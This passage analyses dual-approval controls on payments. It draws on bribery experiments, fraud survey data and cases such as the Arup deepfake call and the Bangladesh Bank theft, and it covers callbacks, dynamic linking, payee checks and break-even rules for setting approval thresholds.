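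Schikora thinks that pairs of officials were better than single officials at working out that cooperating with the firm would be profitable over ten rounds. Pairs were more likely than single officials to go along with large bribes, but not with small ones. Firms offered an average of 4.2 units to pairs, who had to split the bribe, compared with 3.2 to a single official.

However, the experiment tested only part of the deterrence mechanism. An honest official could veto a deal but could not report anyone, and a fixed cost of 4 units stood in for the risk of getting caught. The firm's offer also went to both officials automatically, so neither had to risk making the first approach. In the clerk example, h was zero from the start. The result is a strong warning about checkers who can only reject a deal, but it applies less to checkers who can also call the auditors.

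Conversation between the officials may have been part of the problem. *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four-Eyes Principle* (Horten, 2018), a student's seminar paper, tested this with 177 participants at the University of Passau. Two officials each decided whether to accept a bribe, and the firm got its favour only if both accepted. Only some pairs could chat beforehand, for 30 seconds.

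| | Without chat | With chat |
|---|---|---|
| Individual officials who accepted the bribe | 50% | 52% |
| Pairs in which both accepted | 25% | 41% |
| Pairs in which both made the same choice | 50% | 79% |

Without chat, the pairs' results were exactly what independent decisions would predict (0.5 × 0.5 = 25%). Chatting hardly changed how willing each official was to take a bribe, but it helped willing officials coordinate. The evidence is weak because participants played for snacks and the statistical test treated every bribe as a separate observation, even though the same people made up to five decisions. The experiment also had no group with a single official, so it cannot show whether two officials who cannot chat are better than one.

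Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch, whose experiment Horten describes, put the extra person on the bribers' side. Two potential bribers had to agree, without communicating, to pay an official. The extra briber made no difference in a single game but reduced bribes when the game was repeated. This result is more relevant to a company trying to stop its own staff from paying bribes than to one choosing a payment checker.

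Fan, Ying and colleagues (2019) report in *How Do Intermediaries Affect the Effectiveness of the Four-Eyes-Principle?* that adding a second official reduced corruption in their experiment, which they attribute to greater uncertainty. The benefit disappeared completely when they added an intermediary who knew the lowest bribe the official would accept. Similarly, the clerk in the earlier example is much safer if somebody can tell him in advance which checker will agree.

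These experiments suggest that a second official helps when the parties cannot easily find out what the others will do, but they do not support a general claim that two officials are harder to corrupt than one. Colleagues in the same payments team can usually talk whenever they like, so their situation is closer to the experiments in which adding a person failed.

### Partners who are paid together

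Weisel and Shalvi (2015), in *The collaborative roots of corruption*, studied dishonesty in a game where two people could both gain by lying and nobody could catch them. The first player rolled a die in private and reported the number. The second player saw that report, then did the same. If the two reported numbers matched, each player received that many euros. Otherwise, neither received anything. Each pair played 20 rounds.

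Honest pairs would have reported about 3.3 matches in 20 rolls. The 20 pairs in the experiment reported an average of 16.3, or 81.5%. People who played both roles themselves reported 11, or 55%, so having a partner made lying more common. Half of the second players claimed a match every time.

Weisel and Shalvi then paid the second player €1 per roll whether or not the numbers matched, and reported matches fell from 16.3 to 8.3. Fixing the first player's pay instead had a similar effect. For an organisation running such a scheme, fixing the second player's pay would cut the cost per roll from €8.56 to €2.80, compared with €1.16 if both players had been honest.

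This result is the most direct evidence here for giving a checker separate incentives, but it also shows their limits. The 8.3 matches are still more than twice the number expected from honest reporting, so some second players must have lied to benefit a partner when they had nothing to gain themselves. A checker on a fixed salary may similarly approve a doubtful payment as a favour.

The first player's conduct also seemed to matter. In the five pairs where the first player reported a six every time, the second player always claimed a match. In the other 15 pairs, only five second players always did. With so few pairs, the exact proportions are unreliable, but the pattern suggests that an openly dishonest maker can encourage the checker to join in.

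Unlike a payment checker, the second player was not asked to verify the first player's work, and couldn't have done so because the dice were rolled in private. A payment checker can ask for the invoice, and an auditor can ask her about it later. The experiment is therefore a better guide to how two people behave when they share a bonus and nobody can inspect their work than to how maker-checker controls perform.

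### What fraud examiners report

*Occupational Fraud 2026*, a survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), covers 2,402 cases of people defrauding their own employers that examiners finished investigating between January 2024 and September 2025. The median loss was $104,000, and 49% of cases involved more than one person.

| People involved | Share of cases | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
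| One | 51% | $55,000 |
| Two | 18% | $125,000 |
| Three or more | 31% | $324,000 |

The share of frauds that involve collusion does not measure how often dual approval fails. Suppose employees would attempt 900 frauds alone and 100 with accomplices, and a second approval stops 90% of the lone frauds but none of the collusive ones. That leaves 90 lone frauds and 100 collusive ones, so collusion accounts for 53% of the remaining fraud even though the control stopped 81% of all attempts. A high share of collusion could also mean that few of the victims had a second approval and that large frauds need more people. The survey data are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

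The accomplice is often someone other than the checker. When ACFE asked who else took part, 48% of the answers were other employees, 29% were vendors and 11% were customers. An employee working with a supplier can submit a real invoice with an inflated price. The checker may compare the payment with the invoice and purchase order, find that they match, and approve the payment without knowing about the arrangement.

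The larger losses also do not show how much damage an extra accomplice causes. A second person may make a bigger theft possible, but a thief who could steal millions also has more reason to recruit help and more money to share. Losses also differed by seniority, with a median of $475,000 when an owner or executive committed the fraud and $50,000 when an ordinary employee did.

Examiners identified an override of existing controls as the main weakness in 19% of cases. An override happens when someone sets aside a control that should apply, as when a finance director orders a clerk to release a payment without the usual approval. The main weakness was a lack of controls in 33% of cases and a lack of management review in 18%. Examiners therefore blamed missing controls more often than overrides, which makes Barings look like the more common kind of failure. But "lack of internal controls" is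 a broad category, and the survey does not show how many of these victims lacked a second approval.

The survey has a strong selection effect. ACFE asked each examiner for the largest case they had investigated, so small frauds are under-represented. Examiners also had to have finished the investigation and be reasonably sure who was responsible. The survey excludes undiscovered frauds, which are likely to include some of the best-organised collusion. Tips exposed 43% of the recorded frauds, so a scheme whose members all stay quiet is more likely to be missing from the figures.

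### Frauds that never happened

A prevented fraud usually leaves no record. If a clerk decides that asking the checker to collude is too dangerous, he goes on entering ordinary payments, and the company cannot tell that he ever considered stealing. Even an attempt may leave little evidence. When a checker rejects a payment to an unfamiliar account, the maker can claim he selected the wrong supplier, and the log will show a corrected error.

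This makes it hard to apply the earlier rule that dual control pays for itself when (p₁ − p₂) × L > c. A company that has used dual approval for 20 years can estimate p₂, the yearly chance of a theft with two approvers, from the thefts it has discovered. It has no data from which to estimate p₁, the yearly chance with one approver. If it discovered one theft in that time, dual approval could have prevented no others or a dozen.

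Comparing the number of frauds recorded before and after a company introduces dual approval can also mislead, because a good control may expose frauds as well as prevent them. Suppose a company suffers 20 thefts a year and discovers 30% of them, so it records six. It then introduces a second approval, which cuts thefts to 10 but raises the discovery rate to 70%. The company now records seven thefts a year, one more than before, even though the actual number has halved.

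Comparing companies has similar problems. ACFE examined 18 controls and found that median losses were lower at organisations with each control than at those without it, with a 55% difference for management review. Dual approval was not one of the 18, although management review may overlap with it. Organisations that review payments carefully may also hire better staff or have more honest managers. The survey also includes only organisations that suffered a fraud, so it omits any whose controls deterred every theft. A control that stopped nine small thefts but missed one large one would raise the median loss.

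In a fairer test, researchers would introduce dual approval at randomly chosen companies first, then audit those companies and the others equally thoroughly. If the yearly chance of a serious theft were 1% without the control and 0.5% with it, they would need about 4,700 companies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference within a year. A large bank that provides payment software to thousands of businesses might be able to run such a test.

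## Impersonation and stolen credentials

A dishonest employee has to recruit the checker or hope that she isn't paying attention. An outsider can get past dual approval without an accomplice. He can deceive both approvers with a false payment instruction, or steal both their credentials and approve the payment himself.

Forged emails and stolen passwords need different remedies. Better information may help a checker see through a forged email, but it won't stop someone else from approving the payment with her password. A more secure login keeps a thief out of her account, but she could still be fooled into approving the payment herself.

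### Business email compromise

In business email compromise (BEC), a criminal emails a company posing as someone it trusts and asks for money. The sender may claim to be an executive who needs an urgent transfer or a supplier whose bank account has changed.

The supplier version is especially hard for a checker to catch because the debt is real. Suppose the manufacturer owes $240,000 for machine parts and receives an email, apparently from the supplier, with a new account number. The parts have arrived and the amount is correct, but the account number isn't the supplier's.

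Victims reported losing $3.05 billion to business email compromise (BEC) in 2025, 10% more than in 2024, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). Only investment fraud caused larger reported losses. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 24,768 BEC complaints, with an average loss of about $123,000. These figures exclude victims who never complained and include homebuyers, who usually have no second approver. They show that BEC is a large problem, but they don't measure how often it gets past two people.

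The evidence is better for companies that already had controls. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated nine listed companies that had fallen for these scams. Their losses ranged from $1 million to over $45 million and were mostly unrecovered, according to Downes, Evangelakos and colleagues in *SEC Issues Report of Investigation on Cyber-Related Frauds Perpetrated Against Public Companies*. CCH (2018), a legal publisher, reports that the companies had procedures for managers to approve outgoing wires and for staff to verify changes to suppliers' details.

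According to the law firm White & Case's summary of the SEC's findings, many of the frauds succeeded because employees did not follow these procedures. Other employees missed signs of fraud in the emails, and many asked no questions even when a request was outside their job. The SEC looked only at companies that had lost money, so its report cannot show how many frauds the same controls stopped elsewhere.

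### Reading the same email twice

A checker who reviews the redirected $240,000 payment can compare it with several things, but most of them will agree with the fraud.

| What the checker compares the payment with | Result |
|---|---|
| The email | The account number matches, because the maker copied it from there |
| The supplier record | The account number matches, because a colleague has already updated the record |
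| The purchase order and receiving report | The amount matches, because the company owes the money |
| What the supplier tells her by phone | The account number does not match |

She could also look up last year's payment and see that the account number is different. But a genuine change of account would also change the number, so the difference should not make her much more suspicious.

The same forged email can fool both the maker and the checker, just as a badly written digit misled both punched-card operators. The checker also sees only forgeries good enough to fool the maker. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20 forged requests get past the maker and a checker who reads the same emails catches four of them. If staff instead made a callback for 90% of the requests, and each call exposed the fraud, they would catch 18. Matching that by rereading the emails would take 11 checkers who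 each caught a fifth of the forgeries that reached them, even if their mistakes were unrelated. A callback helps more than another reading because it gives the company new evidence.

A callback doesn't verify a request if the employee uses a phone number from the suspicious email, or one that a clerk recently added to the supplier record at the supposed supplier's request. Replying to the email is no better, because the criminal may be reading the supplier's mailbox. On the call, the employee should also ask the supplier to read out its account number. If the employee reads out the new number and asks for confirmation, a busy accountant at the supplier may just say yes, as a nurse may when told the answer before checking it.

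There appears to be little public data on how many frauds callbacks stop. The FBI describes a case from April 2025 in which a city government in Oregon sent a wire of more than $6 million to a fraudulent account. The receiving bank asked the city's bank to confirm the instructions, but only because it had frozen that account after another fraud in March. The instructions turned out to be false, and the city's bank recalled the wire.

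Calling before paying is much safer than relying on recovering the money. In 2025, an FBI team that asks banks to freeze stolen funds intervened in 3,900 cases and got $679 million frozen out of $1.16 billion, or 58%. These cases included BEC and other kinds of fraud. The recovery rate for all victims is probably lower, since the team can help only those who report the theft, and speed matters a great deal.

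### The Arup video call

In January 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong finance department of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message about a secret transaction, apparently from the company's chief financial officer in the UK. The employee was suspicious at first, according to Fortune (2024), but put his doubts aside after a video call with what looked like the chief financial officer and other colleagues. Hong Kong police said everyone else on the call was an impersonation, Hong Kong Free Press (2024) reported.

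The South China Morning Post reports that the employee received instructions to make 15 transfers to five bank accounts over a week. The transfers totaled HK$200 million, or about $25.6 million. He discovered the fraud when he raised the matter with headquarters, according to Dezeen. Arup said that the criminals had not compromised its internal systems, so the fraud relied on deception rather than stolen credentials.

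The employee looked for confirmation, but the video call that seemed to provide it was part of the fraud. Calling the chief financial officer on a number from the company directory would probably have exposed the fraud, as contacting headquarters eventually did. The demand for secrecy made such a call less likely by giving the employee a reason not to consult anyone who would know whether the transaction was real.

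We cannot tell from these news accounts whether anyone else at Arup had to approve the transfers. If a second employee did, she might have relied on her colleague's report of the meeting. Even if she had joined the call, she would have seen the same familiar faces. The Arup case is therefore weak evidence of how often two approvers fail, but it illustrates why adding a person to a fabricated meeting would not help much.

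Frauds like this still make up a small part of reported BEC. The FBI counted 135 BEC complaints in 2025 that mentioned AI, with losses of $30.3 million, about 1% of the BEC total. The real share may be higher, because victims do not always know that the criminal used AI. Even if its staff cannot spot fake video, a company can prepare for these frauds by requiring them to confirm any unusual payment with a call they place themselves, however convincing the requester looks or sounds.

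### The Bangladesh Bank theft

Bangladesh's central bank, Bangladesh Bank, keeps most of its foreign reserves in an account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. In February 2016 hackers got into the terminals that connected Bangladesh Bank to Swift. They then sent the New York Fed fraudulently authenticated payment orders, according to the US Justice Department. The orders came to about $951 million, according to a later indictment cited in Radio Free Asia's *US Charges Three North Korean Spies for Attempted Cybertheft of $1.3B Worldwide*.

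In a statement reproduced in Reuters' *Here's How the Fed Defended Allegations of Stolen Bangladesh Funds* (2016), the New York Fed said that Swift had "fully authenticated" the payment instructions. The instructions came through Bangladesh Bank's connection, but Swift's authentication does not show whether anyone at the sending bank has approved a payment.

Bangladesh Bank's *Complaint* (2019), in its lawsuit against the Philippine bank RCBC and others, alleges that the hackers stole login details, including some for the Swift system. The complaint's account of the break-in does not show how many employees normally had to approve a payment. But if the hackers had the logins of both a maker and a checker, they could have satisfied a dual approval rule.

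Most of the money was saved by controls outside Bangladesh Bank.

| Payment orders | Amount | What stopped them |
|---|---|---|
| All 35, as first sent | About $951 million | The New York Fed rejected them, apparently because of their format |
| 30 of the 35, when resubmitted | About $850 million | The New York Fed blocked them for sanctions review |
| One to Sri Lanka | $20 million | The New York Fed paid it, but other banks noticed problems and the money came back |
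| Four to the Philippines | $81 million | Nothing stopped them in time |

The hackers resubmitted the orders in the correct format later the same day. Fortune (2016) reported that the New York Fed then approved five of them and blocked the other 30 over sanctions concerns. The Fed considered the 30 potentially fraudulent only afterwards.

The Reuters journalists Das and Spicer traced the sanctions concern to the word "Jupiter", which was in the address of the Philippine bank branch where much of the money was going. Jupiter was also the name of an oil tanker and a shipping company under US sanctions against Iran. The match was a coincidence, and it didn't prevent the hackers from getting $81 million into accounts at the same branch.

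An earlier article in Fortune (2016) gave a different explanation. Officials told Reuters that the Fed became suspicious because the number of orders was unusually high and the money was going to private recipients instead of banks. The New York Fed's own account is probably better evidence of why it first held the payments, though the unusual pattern may have helped its staff recognise the fraud once they looked at them.

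Accounts also differ on who saved the $20 million. In the earlier Fortune article, a misspelling led to a query to Bangladesh Bank, which stopped the payment. According to Bangladesh Bank's complaint, a Sri Lankan bank returned the money because of irregularities. Both may have contributed. In both accounts, someone outside Bangladesh Bank looked at the details of a payment that had already passed authentication.

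Bangladesh Bank tried to stop the other payments too. Its staff emailed and faxed a stop order to New York but could not reach anyone there by phone over the weekend, according to Financial Advisor. On Monday 8 February, the bank sent stop-payment messages to the banks that had passed the money on. Wells Fargo replied that day. Bank of New York Mellon replied the next day that it could not find the transaction. Citigroup did not respond to four messages, according to a Bangladesh Bank document cited in American Banker's *New York Fed Had 'Major Lapse' in Theft, Bangladesh Says*. The complaint alleges that nearly all the money had left the four Philippine accounts by 9 February.

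Spicer and Finkle (2016) reported in *Before massive Bangladesh heist, New York Fed feared such cyber attacks* that New York Fed officials had considered this kind of attack in earlier years but judged it unlikely. After the theft, the two central banks introduced a callback. Before paying an order from Dhaka, the Fed had to phone one of two or three Bangladesh Bank officials and compare the voice with a sample. To get a false order paid, a thief would have needed to deceive or impersonate one of those officials as well as use the bank's Swift connection.

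By August 2016 the New York Fed wanted to drop the callback because it was delaying genuine transfers, according to sources quoted in Fortune (2016). A Bangladesh Bank official wanted more time to improve the bank's own system first. They might have compromised by requiring calls only for payments to new recipients or unusually large ones. Voice samples are less useful now that criminals can clone voices, so the Fed would have to rely more on dialling the right number.

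### Two logins on one network

The court in Choice Escrow thought that a thief was unlikely to trick two employees, but he may need to trick only one if both use the same network. Suppose a thief has a 2% chance each year of breaking into a company's network. Once inside, he has an 80% chance of capturing the maker's login and a separate 80% chance of capturing the checker's.

With a single approver, the yearly chance that an attacker can send a payment is 0.02 × 0.8, or 1.6%. With two approvers it is 0.02 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 1.28%, so requiring the second login reduces the risk by only a fifth.

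Dual approval would be much safer if the checker used a device outside the company's network that the thief had to break into separately. If his chance of doing so were also 1.6% and independent of the first break-in, the risk would fall to 0.016 × 0.016, or about 0.03%. This is a good reason to let the checker approve on a separate phone or tablet, as Citi does. Adding a third approver matters less if all the approvers' logins depend on the same computer system.

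The company also needs a record of its payments that an intruder cannot change. Bangladesh Bank alleges that the hackers erased files and histories to hide what they had done. An employee who reconciles payments using only records on the compromised network may find nothing wrong, but a statement directly from the bank holding the money would show the withdrawals.

### Dynamic linking

If a separate device's code proves only that the checker is present, a thief who controls her computer might still use the code to approve a different payment from the one she intends.

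The European Union's payment rules address this with dynamic linking, which ties an authentication to one amount and one payee. The second Payment Services Directive (2015) introduced the requirement for remote electronic payments, and the detailed standards took effect in September 2019. The payer must be able to see the amount and the payee, and the resulting code must be valid only for those details.

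One way to do this is to calculate the code as

c = F(k, amount, payee),

where k is a secret key stored on the checker's device and F is a function that produces a different code when the inputs change. Suppose she approves €240,000 to account A. If a thief changes the destination to account B, the bank calculates F(k, €240,000, B), finds that it does not match her code, and refuses the payment. Unlike the telegraph test key in the earlier example, this code covers the payee as well as the amount.

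The checker still has to read what the device shows her. If the device displays only a code, or if the thief can change the display, she may authenticate his payment without knowing it. Dynamic linking also does not protect against BEC. The screen will correctly show €240,000 going to the account in the forged email, and she will approve it because she believes the account belongs to the supplier.

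Corporate payments may also get weaker protection than this example suggests. The rules tie the code for a batch of payments to the total and the payees, which does not by itself fix how much each payee receives. Banks need not apply the requirement to dedicated corporate payment systems if the authorities are satisfied that these are at least as secure.

It is hard to measure how much fraud dynamic linking prevents. The EU introduced it together with a broader requirement for two-factor authentication, so a fall in fraud after 2019 could be due to either. Criminals may also have switched from stealing credentials to deceiving the people who hold them.

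### Checking the name on the account

A payee check addresses the part of BEC that dynamic linking does not. Before sending a payment, the payer's bank asks the payee's bank whether the name and account number belong together. The payer learns whether they match, nearly match or do not match, and decides whether to continue. Large British banks introduced this check, called Confirmation of Payee, in 2020. EU law has required banks in the euro area to offer a similar check on euro transfers since October 2025.

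This gives both approvers of the redirected supplier payment evidence that did not come from the forged email. If the new account belongs to someone else, they will see that the account holder's name does not match the supplier's. But the criminal may have prepared an excuse, such as a recent change of company name, so a mismatch should lead to a callback rather than another email.

Mismatches also happen for innocent reasons, such as when a supplier trades under one name and banks under another. Suppose a company makes 10,000 payments, five of them fraudulent. If the check raises a warning for 3% of the genuine payments and four of the five frauds, approvers will see about 304 warnings, only four of them for fraud, and may soon learn to ignore them. If the company instead checks only payments to new or changed accounts, and there are 200 of these, including all five frauds, it will get about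 10 warnings, four of them for fraud, and could reasonably make a callback for each.

A payee name check is only as reliable as the identity checks made by the bank that opened the account. Bangladesh Bank alleges that the accounts set up to receive its money were in the names of people who did not exist, and that RCBC had accepted fake driving licences as identification. Four of RCBC's five welcome letters came back undeliverable. If the payment orders used the same invented names, a payee check would have found a match. The check would not have helped Arup either if the criminals had given the employee the real names of the five account holders.

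Checking that the payee's name matches the account name doesn't stop someone who has both approvers' credentials, because they can dismiss the warning themselves. A bank could block mismatched payments automatically, but this would also block genuine payments to suppliers whose trading names differ from their account names.

Banks can count the payments that customers cancel after a mismatch, but this would overstate the fraud prevented, because some of those customers will only have misspelled the name of an honest supplier. A fall in fraud at the banks that adopt name checks may also be misleading if criminals move their accounts to banks that have not adopted them. Total losses across all banks would be a fairer measure.

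## What an approval costs and how thresholds are set

If a checker's time costs the manufacturer $60 an hour and she spends five minutes on each payment, each approval costs $5 in staff time. Kayhan says Citi charges business customers nothing extra for dual approval, so staff time is the most obvious expense, though it may not be the largest.

Waiting for approval can make a company miss a deadline. Suppose the parts supplier offers a 2% discount for payment within ten days, worth $4,800 on the $240,000 invoice. If waiting for a checker makes the manufacturer miss the discount once in 500 payments, the average cost is $9.60 a payment, nearly twice the cost of the checker's time.

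Checkers also send back payments that the organisation owes. *Business Process Intelligence Challenge 2020* (Klein, Lahann and colleagues, 2020) analysed travel claims at Eindhoven University of Technology. Employees had to resubmit 1,019 of 10,500 domestic claims, and the university eventually paid 978 of those. Some of the rejections must have corrected real mistakes, but they usually delayed a payment rather than preventing it.

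Low-value payments can also take a checker's attention away from large ones. Suppose a checker reviews 20 payments a day averaging $300,000, one in 10,000 is bad, and she stops half of the bad ones. She prevents an average loss of $300 a day. The company then sends her another 80 payments a day averaging $10,000, and the extra work reduces the share she stops to 40%. She now prevents $240 of losses on the large payments and $32 on the small ones, or $272 in total. The company is paying for five times as many approvals, and they prevent $28 less in losses each day.

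### The break-even rule

Let p be the chance that a payment is bad, d the chance that this check alone would stop it, L the loss the company could not recover, and c the cost of the check. Without the check, the company loses p × L on average. The check prevents a share d of that loss, so it pays for itself when

p × d × L > c.

This applies the earlier rule for a year of dual control to a single payment. d excludes bad payments that the bank would have stopped anyway. If the checker notices 60% of bad payments but the bank would have blocked a sixth of those, d is 0.5.

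With c at $5, p at 1 in 10,000 and d at 0.5, approval pays when the loss would exceed $5 / (0.0001 × 0.5), or $100,000. Approving the $240,000 wire prevents an average loss of $12 and uses $5 of the checker's time. But if delay adds another $9.60, the approval costs more than it saves. Sending the invoice to the checker a few days earlier would probably be better than dropping the approval.

The statistician W. Edwards Deming proposed a similar rule for factories in 1986. As Baudin (2017) explains, a factory should divide the cost of inspecting one piece by the cost of accepting a defective one. It should inspect every piece if the share of defective pieces is above that figure, and none otherwise. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* calls this the all-or-none rule. The rule suits a factory that buys thousands of identical parts, but a company's payments may range from $50 to $5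 million, so the same reasoning gives an amount above which payments need approval.

A company can time its checkers to estimate c, but p is much harder to estimate because bad payments are rare. Even if it examines 30,000 payments and finds nothing wrong, it can be only about 95% confident that p is below 1 in 10,000. If p were 1 in 100,000 instead, the threshold would rise from $100,000 to $1 million.

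A sample can at least help a company estimate p, though Deming thought inspecting samples was a waste of money. When the US Department of Energy wanted lighter checks on its invoices, one of GAO's conditions was that the department periodically use a statistical sample to measure the risk of undetected errors.

The people who set a threshold may not bear all its costs. In 2003 the US Defense Finance and Accounting Service asked GAO to exempt it from a rule GAO applied to federal payments. Agencies had to examine every voucher above $2,500 before paying it, but could check only a sample of the rest. The service wanted to use sampling above that limit too, and expected to save $4.2 million a year. GAO refused because the request did not justify the projected saving or make clear how the plan would protect the government. It also warned that certifying officers who relied on the plan without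 GAO's approval risked personal liability. Officers who face that risk have good reason to want more checking than the break-even rule calls for, because they might have to repay a loss themselves while their agency pays for the checks.

### Recoverable payments and new payees

The threshold should be higher when the company can get its money back. GAO (1989) accepted the General Services Administration's plan to audit every utility bill that exceeded its estimate by 15%, but only a random 3% of the others. The agency would keep buying from the same utilities, so it could recover an overpayment from later bills.

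A new vendor offers less security than an established one. GAO's *Validation After Payment on a Sampling Basis* considered a plan by the US housing department to pay invoices of $2,500 or less first and verify a sample afterwards. The plan applied a separate rule to new vendors until they had established a reliable relationship with the department.

If the company expects to recover a share r of an amount A, its loss is (1 − r) × A, and approval saves more than it costs when A exceeds c / (p × d × (1 − r)). The table uses invented figures, with c at $5 throughout.

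| Payment | p | d | r | Approval pays above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wire to a known supplier | 1 in 10,000 | 0.5 | 0 | $100,000 |
| The same, but 80% recoverable | 1 in 10,000 | 0.5 | 0.8 | $500,000 |
| First payment to a new account | 1 in 500 | 0.5 | 0 | $5,000 |
| The same, but the checker sees only the maker's email | 1 in 500 | 0.05 | 0 | $50,000 |

The $30,000 payment to a new account in the last row still needs a check, but approval based on the same email is the wrong one. That approval would cost $5 and prevent an average loss of $3, while a callback that cost $20 and exposed 90% of bad payments would prevent an average loss of $54.

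Bandiera, Best, Khan and Prat tested a different division of authority in a field experiment with public purchasing officers. Their VoxDev summary, *Autonomy*, concludes that elaborate checks before payment probably do more harm than good in many places, and suggests giving officers more freedom and auditing their purchases rigorously afterwards. This makes most sense when the auditor can still question the official and the supplier, which is usually not possible with a thief who has received a wire transfer.

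### Tiers, limits and templates

Companies often set tiers, so that larger payments need more approvals. They can use the break-even rule to set where each tier starts. If each approver stops half of the bad payments they see, a second approver adds 0.25 to the share stopped, because she can stop only what the first one misses. If she is a manager whose review costs $20, her review is worth its cost for payments above $20 / (0.0001 × 0.25), or $800,000. That threshold would be higher if the two approvers tended to miss the same bad payments.

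On these assumptions, the manufacturer would send payments below $100,000 without approval and require one approver for payments up to $800,000, including the $240,000 wire, and two for anything larger.

An approver limit caps the amount a particular person may approve. If the treasurer's limit is $1 million, a thief with her login cannot use it to approve a $5 million payment. But if only the finance director can approve larger payments, those payments will wait whenever he is away. The pool of three approvers that Kayhan recommends solves this problem only if all three have high enough limits.

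A payment template stores a known supplier's name and account number, so the maker enters only the amount and date. Two people can check the account number once, when a colleague creates the template, instead of before every payment. If this reduced p to 1 in 50,000 for later payments, the approval threshold would rise to $500,000. Any change to the account number should put the supplier back under the rules for new accounts.

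However, approving a template is separate from approving a payment. *Four-Eyes Approvals*, documentation from the payment software vendor Atlar, describes a setting that makes two users approve changes to payees and warns that it does not cover payments. A company that relied on this setting alone might still send $2,400,000 instead of $240,000 to the right account. Atlar also lets customers exempt changes from another connected system. This is reasonable if the other system has its own approval process, but otherwise one person using that system may be able to change an account number alone.

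Batch release lowers the cost of approval by letting a checker approve many payments at once. If she spends $5 worth of time on a batch of 200, c falls to 2.5 cents a payment. But if she looks only at the total, she may stop just 2% of the bad payments, and the break-even amount is then $12,500. Batch release can therefore be worthwhile for payments too small to justify individual approval, but for a $240,000 wire it prevents an average loss of only 48 cents, compared with $12 for individual approval.

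### Splitting a payment

A threshold gives people a reason to keep payments just below it. An employee who wants to avoid approval of a $240,000 payment can split it into three payments of $80,000.

Jamie Petrone, a finance director at Yale's medical school, could make and authorise purchases below $10,000 for her department, according to New Hampshire Public Radio (2022). From at least 2013 until 2021, she ordered computers and other electronics and sent them to a company that resold them and paid her. Prosecutors quoted in CrimeOnline's *Former Yale Administrator Defrauds School of Millions in Electronics Purchases* (2022) said she split the purchases to stay below the threshold. WSHU's *Former Yale medical school official gets 9 years for $40M fraud* (2022) reports that the fraud reached $40 million and that she received a nine-year sentence.

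Yale's threshold was not obviously too high for a single order. Using the earlier figures, requiring approval for a $9,900 order would cost $5 and prevent an average loss of about 50 cents. But the break-even rule treats each order as a separate risk, and Petrone's orders were all part of the same fraud.

One remedy is to add up what each employee orders, or what each payee receives, over a month or a year and apply the threshold to the total. A thief may get around a total for each payee by using several accounts. Random checks are harder to avoid, because a payment of any size may be checked.

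If Petrone spent the whole $40 million in orders under $10,000, she placed more than 4,000 of them. Suppose Yale had picked 1% of small orders at random and sent someone to find the equipment, with a 50% chance of exposing her for each false order they checked. She would have had a 37% chance (0.995²⁰⁰) of placing 200 false orders without being caught, and less than a 1% chance of placing 1,000. Even at $100 per visit, the checks would have added only $1 to the average cost of a small order. Reading the order forms would have been cheaper but much less useful, because she falsely stated on internal forms that the hardware was for purposes such as medical studies.

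Most splitting may be less serious. US procurement rules forbid government cardholders to split purchases to stay under a limit, as Jackson Kelly's *Short Take* explains. FEDweek reports that auditors of a federal card programme with just over 13,000 cardholders found about 226,000 potential split purchases worth more than $560 million. The auditors identified them by matching transaction data, so some may have been separate purchases. GAO's *Government Purchase Cards*, a review of small card purchases across the government, found little evidence of potential fraud but did find documentation problems. Some cardholders may split purchases to avoid paperwork rather than to steal.

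### Amdahl's law

Approval also limits how much a company can gain by speeding up the rest of its payment process. Amdahl's law, which comes from computing, gives the size of this limit. If a share f of the total time goes on steps that become s times faster, the whole process becomes

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

times faster. Suppose a payment takes ten minutes, including one minute for approval, so f is 0.9. Making the other steps ten times faster makes the whole process about 5.3 times faster. Even if they took no time at all, the process could be at most ten times faster, because the minute of approval would remain.

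*Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) applies the same formula to hardware design. If writing a design takes 20% of the time, a tool that does it 20 times faster makes the whole process only 1.235 times faster, and no tool could make it more than 1.25 times faster. The paper adds that real work does not follow a simple sequence and depends on when people are available.

Waiting for the checker can add much more time than the minute of approval. If the payment also waits four hours for her to open her queue, it takes 250 minutes in total. Eliminating the nine minutes of other work would then cut that total by only about 4%.

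The tenfold figure is also an upper limit rather than a forecast. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) compared the speed of teams of AI models with that of a single model and found speedups well below Amdahl's limit, even on easily divided tasks.

### Delay and throughput

Delay is the time one payment takes, while throughput is the number of payments the company completes in an hour. A checker who needs a minute for each payment can approve 60 an hour, and two checkers can approve 120, but each payment still takes a minute to check. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), a paper on human effort in work with AI agents, uses Gustafson's law to make a similar distinction. Extra capacity may not finish a fixed task much faster, but can complete more routine tasks in the same time.

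A company that raises throughput by keeping its checkers too busy can make delays worse. In a simple queueing model with one checker, payments arrive at random at an average rate of λ an hour, and she can approve μ an hour. The average time from arrival to approval is 1 / (μ − λ) hours. If she can approve 60 an hour and 50 arrive, a payment takes six minutes on average. If 59 arrive, it takes an hour.

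### How long approvals take

Public data on how long wire transfers wait for approval is hard to find, so the best evidence comes from expense claims and invoices. At Eindhoven, Klein and colleagues found that travel claims took an average of 9 days and 5 hours from first submission to the request for payment, including any time employees spent correcting them. Payment took another 3 days and 13 hours. Approval times varied widely, with a standard deviation of more than 16 days.

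According to the dataset's description, *BPI Challenge 2020*, a claim went to the travel administration, then the budget owner, then the supervisor, and sometimes also to a director. The administration's approval took a median of three minutes but came within five seconds of submission in 696 cases, so software may have given some of these approvals.

Domestic claims took about eight days to approve, although the median claim was for only 43.42, presumably in euros. If one claim in 100 were entirely false and approvers stopped half of those, checking a claim of that size would prevent an average loss of about 22 cents. The checks may also deter employees from inflating their claims, but checking only a random sample could provide much of that deterrence with less work.

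Companies' own figures cover a wider range of organisations but give less detail. *Cycle time in days to approve and schedule T&E reimbursements*, from the benchmarking organisation APQC, gives a median of six days across 5,038 companies. APQC's *Cycle time in days from receipt of invoice until payment is transmitted* gives a median of 15 days across 2,226 companies. The invoice figure is a poor measure of approval time because companies often wait until a bill is nearly due before paying it.

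Amazon Business' *Spend management*, a vendor's page that credits its figures to APQC, reports that manual or poorly performing departments handle about 6,082 invoices per employee each year, while automated or top-performing ones handle at least 23,333. In a working year of 1,800 hours, that is about 18 minutes per invoice for the first group and 5 minutes for the second. These times cover all the work on an invoice, so they do not show how much of it is approval.

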